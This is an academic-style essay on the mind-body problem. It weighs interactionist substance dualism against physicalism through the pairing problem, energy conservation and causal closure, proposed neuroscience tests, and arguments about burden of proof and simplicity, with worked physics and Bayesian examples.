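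Physical causes may not always satisfy the premise in the way Kim needs. McKay reports John Foster's point that laws of chance could create a pairing problem for physical things. Under one imagined law, any metal ball that reaches a certain temperature causes a flash at a random point within a metre. If two balls side by side reach that temperature together, two flashes follow. Each ball seems to have caused one flash, but no distance or direction settles which. A defender of Kim can say that there is then no fact about which ball caused which flash, although it is odd to hold that each flash had a cause but neither had a particular one.

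McKay himself replies that some non-spatial relation unites each soul with its body, and that this relation is basic, so nobody can explain it in other terms. Kim thought that calling the relation "union" only names the mystery. McKay answers that explanations of distance must also stop somewhere. The two cases differ somewhat, because we can measure the distance from a gun to Adam before anyone fires and use it to predict who is in danger. We know of the supposed union only because a certain soul moves a certain body, which is the fact the union was supposed to explain. The same problem arises if a dualist relies on thisness and says that this soul simply has power over this body.

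### Souls with a place

Many dualists have rejected the second premise. Pitts mentions that Henry More and Samuel Clarke thought souls were spread through a region of space, and that some medieval philosophers thought the whole soul was present in every part of the region it occupied. Hasker also gives his emergent souls a location. The Jain soul, which fills its body like lamplight, would be easy to pair with that body, but a Nyaya soul would not be, because every Nyaya soul is everywhere.

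In *Interactionism for the Discerning Mind?*, Shiller reports Kim's objection that putting souls in space leads either to absurdities or to physicalism. Whether it leads to physicalism depends on what "physical" means. If the physical is whatever is not fundamentally mental, a fundamentally mental thing could be in a brain without being physical. A better reason for doubt is that a soul's location can pair it with a brain only if two souls cannot be in the same place. If Strawson's thousand souls could all occupy one head, their location would not determine which of them had raised the arm.

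Shiller argues that the problem returns inside the brain. To pick up a cup of tea, a soul has to excite certain neurons without exciting their neighbours. The neurons that control the hands differ from those that control the feet mainly in their connections, and not systematically in their internal make-up. The soul also could not rely on one special neuron for each action, because complex plans involve patterns of activity across many cells. A soul located in the right head, or united with the right brain, would still need some way to reach the right cells.

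He holds that a theory becomes less plausible the more unexplained differences in causal power it contains, and interactionists need a huge number of them. He does not claim that this makes interaction impossible.

An interactionist might answer that laws connect mental states with whole patterns of neural firing. Some such laws must already exist in the other direction, since one pattern causes an experience of red and another an experience of green. Particular decisions might likewise cause particular patterns, which would make a soul's control over neurons no stranger than its perception of colors. But nobody knows how to state such laws, so Shiller's complaint about unexplained differences remains.

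Brenner (2024), in *Arguments against Substance Dualism, Part 2*, argues that many physicalists have a pairing problem of their own. If a person is a physical object made of parts, something must pair that person with those parts, and he thinks this pairing would be just as unexplained as the pairing of a soul with a body. He concludes that the objection to dualism is "indecisive at best". A physicalist could reply that a person is nothing more than the parts in a certain arrangement, so there are not two things to pair. Physicalists who think a person is an object distinct from the particles that make it up cannot give that reply.

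### The conservation of energy

Leibniz raised an objection from physics. Descartes had thought that the total amount of motion in the world stays the same, and he measured it without regard to direction. On that view, a soul could steer particles in the brain without changing the total. Leibniz pointed out that the conserved quantity is momentum, which is mass times velocity and depends on direction, so a soul that merely deflected a particle would change it.

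Most critics now talk about energy. Cucu and Pitts state their argument in roughly this way:

1. If non-physical minds acted on brains, energy would not be conserved in brains.
2. Energy is conserved in brains.
3. So non-physical minds do not act on brains.

Some property dualists face the same argument. *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* gives the example of someone who thinks that the deliciousness of pizza is non-physical and partly causes people to take a second helping.

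"Conserved" cannot mean that the amount of energy in a brain stays constant, because blood continually brings in fuel and carries away heat. It means that the energy in any region changes only by as much as flows across the boundary. Cucu and Pitts compare this to counting people in a room, where nobody is born or dies and the number changes only when someone uses a door. Physicists express it with the *continuity equation*:

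∂*ρ*/∂*t* + ∇·*J* = 0

Here *ρ* is the energy per unit volume at a point, and ∂*ρ*/∂*t* is how fast it is rising. *J* is the flow of energy, and ∇·*J* is how fast energy is flowing out from that point. If ∂*ρ*/∂*t* and ∇·*J* add up to zero, any energy that a place gains has flowed in from the space around it.

If a soul acted on the brain, the equation would need another term at the places and times where it acted:

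∂*ρ*/∂*t* + ∇·*J* = *s*

The source term *s* is the rate at which energy appears without coming from anywhere nearby, and it is negative if energy vanishes. Where neither happens, *s* is zero and the original equation holds. The philosopher Mario Bunge feared that "physics, chemistry, biology, and economics would collapse" if minds could move matter. Pitts answers that a small *s* inside living brains would make no difference to refrigerators or stars.

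### When energy is conserved

Physicists derive conservation of energy from a condition, which the mathematician Emmy Noether stated in general form in 1918, so they have not established premise 2 for every system. In theories of the standard kind, energy is conserved if the laws governing a system are the same at all times, and momentum is conserved if they are the same at all places. The converse also holds, so energy is not conserved if the laws vary with time.

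Pitts illustrates this with a falling object. Let its mass be *m*, its height *z*, its upward velocity *v* and its upward acceleration *a*, and let *g* be the strength of gravity. Its energy is

*E* = ½*mv*² + *mgz*

Suppose that *g* can change over time. The rate of change of the energy is then

d*E*/d*t* = *mva* + *mgv* + *mz* d*g*/d*t*

A falling object accelerates downwards at *g*, so *a* = −*g* and the first two terms cancel. That leaves

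d*E*/d*t* = *mz* d*g*/d*t*

The energy stays constant unless something makes *g* vary. For a 1 kg object on a shelf 2 metres up, a rise in *g* from 9.8 to 9.9 metres per second squared adds 0.2 joules.

In this model, the changing *g* stands for a soul's influence on matter. A person's decisions affect their brain during their lifetime but not Mars a century earlier, so the influence varies with time and place. By Noether's result, neither energy nor momentum is conserved where the influence acts. Cucu and Pitts therefore accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. Energy is conserved wherever nothing outside the physical world acts, and an interactionist believes that something outside it acts on brains. Asserting premise 2 without examining any brains assumes that the interactionist is wrong.

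Dualists who try to keep premise 2 do less well. C. D. Broad suggested that the mind only redistributes energy, without changing the total. But if energy disappears at one point and reappears at another without crossing the space between, the continuity equation fails at both points. W. D. Hart suggested that physical energy turns into mental energy, but Cucu and Pitts ask what rate of change in a belief would offset a speed of 2 metres per second in a 1 gram mass. Lowe once suggested that the mind might act without creating energy by slightly altering a physical constant, such as the strength of gravity, but the example of the shelf shows why this fails.

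Robin Collins argued that dualism can't be faulted for violating energy conservation, because energy is not conserved in general relativity anyway. Pitts thinks general relativity makes the problem worse for dualists. In the simplest case he considers, Einstein's equations allow a non-physical influence only if it is the same at every place and time, which rules out the influence of a human decision. He leaves open whether this case is representative.

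A physicalist may reply to Cucu and Pitts that energy has been conserved in every system anyone has checked carefully, so there is no reason to expect brains to be different. Part of the answer is that interactionists also expect steam engines to conserve energy, so evidence from steam engines does not favor either side. But someone could defend any exception to any law in this way. Cucu and Pitts admit that, without arguments for interactionism, doubting conservation in the brain would be like thinking that energy is conserved everywhere except on Venus. How seriously to take the exception therefore depends on how good those arguments are and on what researchers find when they look for it in the brain.

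### The argument from causal closure

Another argument does not mention energy. Philosophers call it the causal closure argument, or the exclusion argument:

1. Some mental events cause physical events.
2. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
3. The physical effects of mental events do not regularly have two separate sufficient causes.
4. So the mental events that cause physical events are themselves physical.

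Suppose a woman decides to wave and her arm goes up. By premise 2, something physical, presumably in her brain, was enough to raise it. By premise 3, her decision was not a second sufficient cause. So if her decision raised her arm, her decision was that physical cause. An epiphenomenalist avoids this conclusion by rejecting premise 1. An interactionist has to reject premise 2 or premise 3.

Some physical events may happen by chance, in which case nothing is sufficient to cause them. *Varieties of Causal Closure* describes the usual remedy, which is to claim that physical causes fix either the effect or the chances of the possible effects.

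The crucial premise is causal closure. McKay complains that physicalists often take it for granted, which begs the question against dualists. But some physicalists have argued for it. Andrew Melnyk points to the many cases in which scientists have found physical causes for things that once seemed to need another kind of explanation. McKay considers this very weak evidence about the brain. The strength of the evidence depends on which cases we count. The discovery that chemistry explains digestion is little evidence about decisions, since Descartes already thought that digestion was mechanical. Discoveries about nerve cells are much more relevant, because a soul that moved the body would have to act on them.

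David Papineau makes a historical case of this kind, arguing that physiology persuaded people to reject special vital or mental forces. Scientists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries could believe in such forces in addition to gravity. In his view, the conservation of energy limited what these forces could do but did not exclude them. By the 1950s and 1960s, he argues, researchers had good evidence that physical events have physical causes even inside living bodies, and this evidence explains why materialism spread among philosophers when it did. In 1952, for example, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the nerve impulse by the flow of sodium and potassium ions across a cell's outer membrane.

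This is a substantial but not conclusive reason to believe in closure. Physiologists have explained how an impulse starts and travels in a single nerve cell, and they found no step that needed a mental force. But they have not traced a complete chain of causes through a human brain to a decision. Koksvik (2006) goes further in *In Defence of Interactionism*, arguing that there is no credible evidence for closure at all. That seems too strong. If the same few mechanisms account for every nerve cell that researchers have studied closely, it is reasonable to expect them to account for the rest, unless there is reason to think the rest are different.

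### Cucu's challenge

In *Turning the Tables* (2023), Cucu argues that neuroscience favors the interactionist. He considers actions that no outside signal prompts, as when a laboratory volunteer moves a finger whenever she likes. Before such a movement, activity increases in a series of brain areas. On the account he follows, the increase begins in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, and ends in the motor cortex, which sends signals to the muscles through the spinal cord. He asks what makes the first cells in the series fire faster.

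He goes through the physical candidates and rejects them all:

- An outside stimulus is not available, because the experiments exclude one.
- Hormones act too slowly.
- Pacemaker cells, which fire without input from other cells, are as far as he knows found only in the heart, and they are too regular.
- Stray chemicals that force open the channels in a cell's membrane come from outside the body, and many are poisons.
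- Unusually fast molecules might knock a channel open, but too rarely.
- Quantum events are unlikely to occur in the right pattern.

If nothing physical supplied the energy that opened the channels, he concludes, energy was not conserved and something non-physical acted.

The list has at least one serious mistake. Pacemaker neurons do exist in the brain, and some are in the basal ganglia, where Cucu's series begins. They can fire regularly on their own and less regularly when other cells affect them.

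It is also doubtful that the series has a first cell. Brain activity never stops, and a 2012 model by Aaron Schurger and colleagues suggests that its random fluctuations influence when a spontaneous movement starts. Similarly, waves in a harbour may spill over the wall when several happen to coincide, without any special first wave. Cucu replies that the brain is measurably different just before an action, that this difference needs an explanation, and that the mind might cause the fluctuations. But if chance fluctuations sometimes cross a threshold, that would explain the difference.

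The main weakness of this argument is that it includes no measurement of missing energy. Cucu cannot think of a plausible physical source for the energy, and he infers from this that it has none. He acknowledges that researchers have not studied the question directly and may yet find a physical mechanism. His argument is a fair criticism of anyone who says that scientists have completely explained voluntary action, but it is not yet evidence for a soul.

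### Can a soul act if closure is true?

Some dualists accept that there is a sufficient physical cause for every bodily movement and still try to find work for the soul.

One way is to reject premise 3 and say that movements have two sufficient causes, one physical and one mental. An obvious objection is that if the physical cause already settles everything about the movement, the mental cause contributes nothing. Eugene Mills, who defends the two-cause view, answers that a sufficient cause need not settle everything about its effect. A rock is enough to break a window, but if this is the third window to break this year, the rock didn't make it the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a possible reply, that being third concerns how this breakage relates to others. A woman who decides to wave thinks that she made her arm go up, not that she gave its rising a place in some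 series, yet on the two-cause view her arm would have gone up even if her soul had done nothing.

Another approach uses quantum mechanics. If physical laws fix only the chances of certain events, a soul might choose among the possible outcomes without causing anything the laws forbid. John Eccles and Friedrich Beck proposed that this happens where one neuron passes a signal to another. But suppose the physical facts give a signal a 30 percent chance of being released. If the soul raises that to 60 percent when its owner wants to wave, the laws no longer give the right chances, and closure is false after all. If the rate stays at 30 percent, people's decisions have to fit whatever pattern chance would have produced. Pitts also quotes a 1999 study by the biologist David Wilson, who estimated the smallest disturbance that could make a neuron fire and found it significantly greater than quantum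 uncertainty allows. Defenders of the proposal think the brain may be so finely balanced that tiny differences grow into large ones.

In *Causal closure principles and emergentism*, Lowe argues that some forms of dualism are consistent with the strongest plausible version of causal closure. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proposal in which a brain event *P* causes a mental event *M* at the same moment, and *M* then causes the movement *E*. Since there is no delay between *P* and *M*, a scientist sees *P* followed by *E*, just as the laws of physics predict. *M* is a necessary link between *P* and *E*, but no instrument could reveal it.

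This seems to require an extraordinary coincidence, because *M* always has exactly the effect one would have expected *P* alone to have. Lowe doubted that it makes sense to call a basic law a coincidence. Ralph Weir objects that the theory is needlessly complicated. If *P* is always followed by *E*, it is simpler to say that *P* causes both *M* and *E*, which is epiphenomenalism. Lowe's view has one advantage over epiphenomenalism, since it lets a toothache help cause the belief that one has it. But it also implies that the brain triggers every mental event that moves the body, so the soul never starts anything by itself.

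### What to measure

An interactionist who accepts a source term in the continuity equation predicts that, when someone decides to move, the energy going into some part of the brain will not balance the energy coming out.

Pitts explains that checking whether matter moves as a physical theory's equations say it should is more practical than checking energy, because the formula for energy depends on the details of the theory. Simply putting a meter on a brain would not show whether a soul acts on it. Researchers could instead record the voltage, chemistry and incoming signals at a group of neurons, predict when the channels in their membranes will open, and compare the prediction with what happens. The comparison would be most useful for cells that become active before voluntary movements.

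The experiment would also need to be accurate enough to detect a soul's effects. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, quoted by Pitts, notes that these effects might be too small to have shown up so far, but adds that interactionists have to give some reason to think so. Wilson's estimate sets a minimum for these effects, because a soul that never disturbs a neuron enough to change its firing cannot move an arm by making neurons fire. If measurements finer than this minimum found no discrepancy in the cells that lead to voluntary movement, they would count heavily against this kind of interaction. The neuroscientist Peter Clarke thought the evidence from neuroscience as a whole already left room, at most, for a soul that acts on the brain only in special cases such as free choice.

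The best evidence for interaction would be ion channels that repeatedly opened without enough physical cause just before people decided to move, but not under anaesthesia or in slices of brain tissue kept alive in a dish. Other laboratories would have to replicate this after ruling out heat, stray molecules and unrecorded signals.

Even then, the discrepancy would not have to come from a soul. Cucu thinks a genuine failure of conservation would mean that something non-physical had acted. But the missing energy in radioactive decay turned out to have a physical explanation, the neutrino, and missing energy in the brain would also suggest an unknown physical source at first. The case for a mind would be stronger if the size and place of the discrepancy depended on *what* a person was deciding, in a way that no physical difference between the decisions could explain.

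The table shows what each view implies about a complete and exact record of a working brain.

| View | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| Physicalism that accepts closure | Physical causes account for every event or its chances |
| Interaction with a source term | Energy fails to balance where and when the mind acts |
| Interaction through quantum events | Outcomes near decisions differ from the predicted chances, unless decisions happen to match them |
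| Two sufficient causes | The same as physicalism |
| Lowe's simultaneous mental causes | The same as physicalism |
| Epiphenomenalism | The same as physicalism |

A dualist who holds one of the last three views has nothing to fear from neuroscientists, but cannot expect any support from them either.

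## Whether dualists or physicalists bear the burden of proof

No recording of a brain, however exact, could decide between physicalism and some forms of dualism. Physicalists often say that the burden of proof then falls on dualists, because dualists believe in something extra. Some dualists answer that it falls on physicalists, because minds plainly seem non-physical.

### Three kinds of burden

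"Burden of proof" can mean at least three things.

In a debate, the burden of proof is the duty to support what one has asserted. If a dinner guest says the house is haunted, the others may ask for her reasons, and she can't just tell them to prove that it isn't. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* calls this a "dialectical" burden and explains that it can shift. Once she has given decent reasons, the others have to answer them. The burden also depends on what people already accept. Because people already accept that dinosaurs are extinct, only someone who denies it has to argue the point.

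"Burden of proof" can also mean that one belief is the default when evidence is lacking. A criminal court acquits the defendant unless the prosecution proves guilt. In the nineteenth century Richard Whately, a logician and archbishop, called such a default a "presumption", which stands until someone gives a good enough reason against it. Courts have a practical reason to presume innocence, since they consider it worse to punish an innocent person than to free a guilty one. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* discusses Tim Dare and Justine Kingsbury's argument that such defaults are rarely legitimate when the only aim is to find the truth. That seems right about souls, since someone with no evidence either way can suspend judgment without risking anything like a wrongful conviction.

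Finally, a claim can have a low starting probability. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for any telescope to detect. Almost everyone would deny that it exists rather than suspend judgment, because we know where teapots come from and have no reason to think anyone has put one there. A critic who says souls are improbable in the same way should be able to say what background knowledge makes them so.

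### Physicalism is also an assertion

Someone who says "there are souls" and someone who says "there are only physical things" are both making assertions, and both owe reasons for them. Someone who says only "I have seen no good reason to believe in souls" owes much less, but has not claimed that physicalism is true.

People can prove some negative claims, although physicalists sometimes object that nobody can. A family, for example, can easily prove there is no piano in their flat by looking in every room. A search for souls is harder because people disagree about what would count as finding one. This makes "there are no souls" hard to support, but it does not make the claim true by default.

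Physicalists also hold that the physical facts *necessitate* the facts about minds, so that zombies, beings physically just like us that feel nothing, are impossible. This is a stronger claim than that nobody has found a soul. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* quotes a principle that William Lycan proposed in 2003, that anyone who calls something impossible when it is not obviously impossible "owes us an argument". By this principle, a critic who says that souls are impossible owes an argument, and so does a physicalist who says that zombies are. The principle is a reasonable rule about who should speak next in a debate, but it doesn't make souls or zombies any more likely.

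### Ockham's razor

The best-known reason for giving dualism a low starting probability is Ockham's razor, the advice not to posit more things than we need. Lycan quotes J. J. C. Smart, who wrote in 1959 that he found it "frankly unbelievable" that physics should explain everything except sensations. Smart admitted that this was "largely a confession of faith", but he also argued that if each kind of mental state always occurs with one kind of brain state, the simplest explanation is that they are the same state, known in two ways. Otherwise there must be extra laws of nature linking brain states to sensations, which he found suspicious. Smart called such sensations "nomological danglers", because those laws would connect them to the rest of nature but they would have no effects themselves.

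Gertler divides simplicity into *parsimony* (fewer basic kinds of thing) and *elegance* (fewer basic laws). If physical explanations could cover everything, physicalism would be simpler in both senses. She suspects this is why people feel dualists have more to prove.

But simplicity decides only between theories that fit the data equally well, as Gertler points out. A doctor should prefer to diagnose one illness instead of two if the one accounts for every symptom, but not if it leaves the patient's rash unexplained. The main arguments for dualism are attempts to show that physicalism fails to account for some of the data.

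In Frank Jackson's knowledge argument, published in 1982, Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about color vision without ever seeing a color. When she goes outside and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she has learned a new fact, the physical facts were not all the facts. Some physicalists reply that she has only found a new way to think about a fact she already knew, like a reader who knows that Mark Twain was born in Missouri and then hears that Samuel Clemens was. If that reply succeeds, dualism and physicalism both fit the data, and physicalists can appeal to simplicity.

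Lycan agrees that parsimony counts only when nearly everything else is equal. He adds that the correlations Smart relied on "have never materialized". He thinks neuroscientists could not find a brain feature common to everyone who believes that a Frenchman has been assassinated in Trafalgar Square. This example is weaker against an argument about sensations such as pain, and Lycan acknowledges that Smart never thought beliefs matched kinds of brain state.

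It is also unclear why a simpler theory should be more likely to be true. Gertler reports Michael Huemer's objection that it is circular to defend simplicity by pointing out that scientists prefer simple theories and make successful predictions with them. We infer that a successful theory is true because its truth is the simplest explanation of its success, so this defense already treats simplicity as a sign of truth. But dualists should be careful with this objection. When Strawson asked how a dualist professor could know that he had one soul and not a thousand, the sensible answer was that one is enough, and a dualist who rejects Ockham's razor has to give up that answer.

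### Melnyk's evidence and a reply

Melnyk (2007), in *A Case for Physicalism about the Human Mind*, supports physicalism with two kinds of evidence. One is the past success of physical explanations, which he also uses to defend causal closure. He thinks that scientists' success in explaining chemical reactions, living cells, weather and stars physically is some evidence that minds are physical too, just as the discovery that all other plants run on biochemistry is some evidence that carnivorous plants do.

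Melnyk rejects the possible objection that nobody should be surprised to find that rocks and rivers are physical. Each kind of rock might have consisted of its own kind of matter, and as late as 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad could plausibly claim that chemical phenomena were something more than physical ones.

As with closure, the strength of this evidence depends on how similar the cases are. A dualist will say that minds are unlike rocks and cells because experience has a felt quality.

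Melnyk's other evidence is the dependence of the mind on the brain. Brain scans show distinctive activity when people do mental arithmetic, picture a scene, or attend to a part of the body that nothing is touching. We should expect this if mental states are physical states of the brain. Dualists can explain it too, but Melnyk argues that they need a huge number of extra basic laws to link mental states to brain activity. He also asks why non-physical minds would depend on the brain in this way, since their states might have interacted mostly among themselves, with the brain only relaying signals from the senses and to the muscles.

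Paul Churchland had used the same dependence against substance dualism in 1984. He argued that if the mind needed the brain only for sensory input and for carrying out decisions, brain damage should leave reasoning, emotion and consciousness largely intact, but often it does not. He thought this came close to "an outright refutation". Lycan replies that dualists need not limit the brain to those two roles. A soul might need a brain for complicated reasoning, just as most people need a calculator for hard sums. He concedes that this view is implausible to anyone who isn't already a dualist.

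The mind's detailed dependence on the brain is evidence against souls, although Lycan is right that it does not refute dualism. We should expect this dependence if the mind is physical, whereas the existence of a soul merely allows for it. Similarly, if one forecaster says that it will rain on Tuesday and another says that it may rain this week, rain on Tuesday fits both forecasts but supports the first more strongly. The mind's dependence on the brain is hardly any evidence against property dualism, since a property dualist can also hold that the brain does the thinking.

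Goetz and Taliaferro (2007), in *Objections to Melnyk's Case for Physicalism*, reply that an economical explanation has no merit if it eliminates what it was supposed to explain. They think physicalists eliminate both how pain feels, which they call its "ouchiness", and free choice. They say we know about both from our own case. They argue, for example, that Melnyk's decision to write his essay had a purpose but no cause. They also argue that researchers who discover that certain brain events accompany pain must already be dealing with two kinds of event.

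The point about pain is fair, since explaining why people wince does not explain pain. The point about choice is weaker. A man who picks tea over coffee may not notice anything causing his choice, but that doesn't show that nothing caused it. The argument about correlations fails because two sets of observations can correlate when both are of the same thing. Astronomers once tracked the morning star and the evening star separately, and later found that both were Venus.

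Internet Infidels' page *Andrew Melnyk* summarizes Melnyk's rejoinder, in which he complains that Goetz and Taliaferro neither engaged with his positive case nor gave an example of human behavior that only a dualist could explain. Property dualists can answer that the main difficulty is explaining why any behavior comes with feelings, not explaining the behavior itself.

### Claims of parity

Some philosophers think the two sides are about even. In 2009, Lycan concluded that the arguments for both materialism and dualism fail, and that materialism "is not significantly better supported than dualism". He had been a materialist for forty years and remained one, but he admitted, "I do not proportion my belief to the evidence".

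The argument from causal closure, for instance, needs one further reason to rule out epiphenomenalism and another to rule out the view that actions have two sufficient causes. According to Lycan, physicalists can offer only parsimony for either. This leaves out another objection to epiphenomenalism, which is that it has trouble explaining how people know and remember their pains. Lycan is more persuasive in replying to Churchland's argument that human beings are the wholly physical outcome of a purely physical process, evolution. He says that this assumes the point in dispute, and that a soul able to move a body could help an animal survive.

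Meixner (2005), in *Physicalism, Dualism, and Intellectual Honesty*, claims that dualism is "rationally at least on a par with physicalism". He asks us to imagine that brain research goes as well as it could, so that researchers know the exact physical conditions under which each mental event occurs. He argues that they still would not have shown that the mental event *is* a physical event, so anyone who says it is has moved from science into metaphysics.

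Gertler also argues that observation can't show that something *must* be so. When we see a cat on a mat, we learn that cats can be on mats, but not that they must be. Even if pain always occurred together with a certain kind of brain activity, it could be non-physical and linked to that activity by a law of nature. She compares this to a séance in which lighting candles and reciting incantations summons spirits in a lawlike way. The spirits would not be physical, however reliable the method. Physicalists therefore need armchair reasoning as much as dualists do.

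Neuroscientists usually leave the question open. *Materialism*, a preprint on the mind-body problem, quotes a journal article's phrase "the neural basis of pain processing", which both dualists and physicalists could accept.

These points show that experimental results alone do not establish physicalism, but not that the two views are equally well supported. The belief that the Sun will rise tomorrow and the belief that it won't both go beyond anything we have observed, but the first is much more reasonable.

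Meixner's definitions also help his case. He defines dualism as the view that at least one mental thing is non-physical, and physicalism as the view that every mental thing is identical with something physical, so a single exception would make dualism true. He denies that physicalism is true merely if physical facts necessitate mental ones. The lengths of a triangle's sides, for example, determine its angles, but having certain angles is a different property from having sides of certain lengths, because a small triangle and a large one can have the same angles. Meixner is right that these properties differ, but once the three sides are drawn, nothing more has to be added to get the angles, and many physicalists claim only that minds likewise require nothing beyond the physical.

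### The charge of unequal standards

Carl Sagan popularized the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and Hume had argued similarly about miracles. Deviatko (2025), in *Mind-Body Dualism and Asymmetry of Standards of Evidence*, accepts that dualism is an extraordinary claim, given the success of the natural sciences, and that demanding more of dualists is not necessarily a mistake. But he objects that philosophers do not examine physicalists' assumptions with the same care.

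One of his examples is Jackson's own later rejection of the knowledge argument. Deviatko borrows a reconstruction of Jackson's reasoning from Howard Robinson:

1. If the knowledge argument is sound and causal closure is true, then the felt qualities of experience have no effects.
2. It is untenable that they have no effects.
3. So either the knowledge argument is unsound or closure is false.
4. The success of science commits us to closure.
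5. So the knowledge argument is unsound.

These steps don't identify a mistake in the story of Mary. Deviatko objects that Jackson assumed closure, a philosophical premise that needs its own defence, while dualists have to argue for every step.

It can be fair to reject an argument without finding the mistake in it. People who watch a magician saw a woman in half are entitled to conclude that there is a trick, even if they can't say what it is, because they have excellent evidence about what saws do to people. Whether Jackson was entitled to his conclusion depends on the evidence for closure, which is substantial but much less complete than the evidence about saws. The charge of unequal standards is therefore fair only against physicalists who assume closure without arguing for it.

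Deviatko also thinks the knowledge argument is the extraordinary evidence dualists need, but this is doubtful. Evidence for a claim is extraordinary if it would be very surprising unless the claim were true, as correct descriptions of the hidden pictures in hospitals would have been. Many physicalists expect Mary to be struck by her first sight of red, because they think reading about an experience puts a brain in a different state from having one.

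### How things seem

Some dualists say that common sense makes dualism the default. Bogardus (2012), in *Undefeated dualism*, asks readers to imagine having a terrible pain while watching their own brain on a perfect scanner. He thinks it seems obvious that the pain is not the brain activity on the scanner, and he quotes several physicalists who report the same impression, including David Papineau and Daniel Dennett. Bogardus argues that we should believe things are as they seem unless we have a reason not to, so we should be dualists unless somebody provides such a reason. Meixner likewise says that physicalists have the burden of proof because appearances favor dualism.

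This is a reasonable rule for everyday life, but an impression is good evidence only if we would be less likely to have it if it were false. The Earth would seem to stand still whether or not it moved. Physicalists can say the same about pain. Watching a brain on a screen is so different from feeling a pain that the two experiences would seem to be of different things even if they were not. Physicalists disagree on the details, however. In *Reply to Kirk and Melnyk*, Papineau (2003) notes that Melnyk, a fellow materialist, has raised questions about Papineau's attempt to explain why mind and brain seem distinct.

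Bogardus accepts that a bad track record can undermine an impression. Mathematicians count the set of whole numbers and the set of even numbers as the same size, because each whole number pairs off with its double, yet it seems obvious that there are more whole numbers. He examines several proposed reasons to distrust our impressions about the mind and finds none of them good enough. But a physicalist does not need to show that these impressions are usually wrong, because we would probably have them whether dualism or physicalism was true.

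Common sense also supports belief in souls less than dualists suggest. The same person says "I have a headache" and "I weigh 70 kilos", and the second remark is hard to take literally if the speaker is a soul. The impression that Bogardus describes is about a pain, so even if we trust it, it supports non-physical properties and not a non-physical thing that has them.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers can show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose, for simplicity, that dualism and physicalism are the only possibilities. Before considering some body of evidence, a woman thinks physicalism is nine times as likely as dualism. Her *prior odds* are 9 to 1, which gives dualism a 10 percent chance. She then decides that the evidence is three times as likely if dualism is true as if physicalism is true.

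Let *D* be dualism, *M* physicalism and *E* the evidence. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating probabilities,

*P*(*D* | *E*) / *P*(*M* | *E*) = [*P*(*D*) / *P*(*M*)] × [*P*(*E* | *D*) / *P*(*E* | *M*)] = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3

If someone starts with odds of 9 to 1 for physicalism and then finds evidence that is three times as likely on dualism as on physicalism, her odds fall to 3 to 1, which gives dualism a 25 percent chance. The evidence favors dualism, but she should still think physicalism more likely. To make the two views equally likely, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely on dualism.

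The table gives the chance of dualism for other starting points and other judgments of the evidence.

| Prior odds for physicalism | Evidence 3 times likelier on dualism | Evidence equally likely on both | Evidence 3 times likelier on physicalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 3% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 9 to 1 | 25% | 10% | 4% |
| 1 to 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Two people can both give dualism a 25 percent chance for opposite reasons. One starts at odds of 9 to 1 for physicalism and thinks the evidence favors dualism, while the other starts at even odds and thinks the evidence favors physicalism. Neither would learn anything from being told who has the burden of proof. They need to discuss the prior odds and the evidence.

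The numbers may also explain Lycan's position. If he thinks the arguments on both sides are about equally strong but found dualism very unlikely before considering them, he can consistently remain a materialist. If he had good reasons for that starting point, he may be ignoring the evidence less than he fears.

A physicalist who starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of physicalism has to explain where those odds come from. If she bases them on the record of physical explanation, she cannot count that record again as evidence. Dualists also have to avoid double counting. Gertler describes the knowledge argument and the zombie argument as variations on one theme, that we cannot work out the facts about experience from the physical facts. If physicalists could explain why we cannot, both arguments would lose most of their force, so the second adds little to the first. Even if each argument alone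 would cut the physicalist's odds by a factor of three, dualists could not multiply the two factors to bring the odds to even.

### Do believers in souls owe more?

Most of these arguments concern experiences, not souls. Property dualism would be true if there were a soul with non-physical mental properties, but it could also be true without souls. Substance dualism therefore cannot be more likely than property dualism. For example, if there is a 25 percent chance that some mental properties are non-physical, and a 50 percent chance that souls exist if they are, then the chance that souls exist is 12.5 percent.

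Lycan (2012), in *Is property dualism better off than substance dualism?*, instead compares belief in souls with the view that brains have non-physical properties but there are no souls. He considers nine common objections to belief in souls, and then two that apply only to the other view.

| Objection | Which view it damages more |
|---|---|
| Souls are not needed to explain any publicly known fact | Belief in souls, slightly |
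| Mental life depends on the brain | Belief in souls, slightly |
| Nothing pairs a soul with one body | Belief in souls, slightly |
| Natural selection could not have produced it | Belief in souls, slightly |
| It could not act on a body | Neither |
| It has no location | Neither |
| It would break the laws of physics | Neither |
| We could not know other people's minds | Neither |
| Nothing makes a mind one mind and not another | Neither |
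| Purely material parts could not add up to something with non-physical properties | The view without souls |
| A physical brain could not be aware of its own non-physical properties | The view without souls |

Lycan thinks the objection about material parts is serious. If a brain consists entirely of matter, it is hard to see how any arrangement of that matter could produce a non-physical property. It is less puzzling that a non-physical thing has non-physical properties, although one can still ask where the thing came from. A property dualist might say that mental properties are basic, like electric charge. Churchland objected that even single particles can have charge, while mental properties seem to occur only in large, very complex physical systems.

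Lycan concedes too much to substance dualists about what distinguishes one mind from another. He says that a soul's identity depends on the body it interacts with. But a thousand souls might all interact with one body, as in Strawson's example, and a soul that outlived its body would no longer interact with any. A property dualist can count minds by counting brains, even though a brain's edges are vague.

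He concludes that property dualism is "perhaps a little better off" than substance dualism. He calls this verdict magnanimous because he thinks the two objections to property dualism outweigh its four small advantages. But he compares the views only as theories and sets aside the arguments for them. To argue for the view, a property dualist can start from a pain, which most physicalists agree exists, and has to show that the way it feels is not physical. A substance dualist also has to show that what feels the pain is neither the brain nor the living animal.
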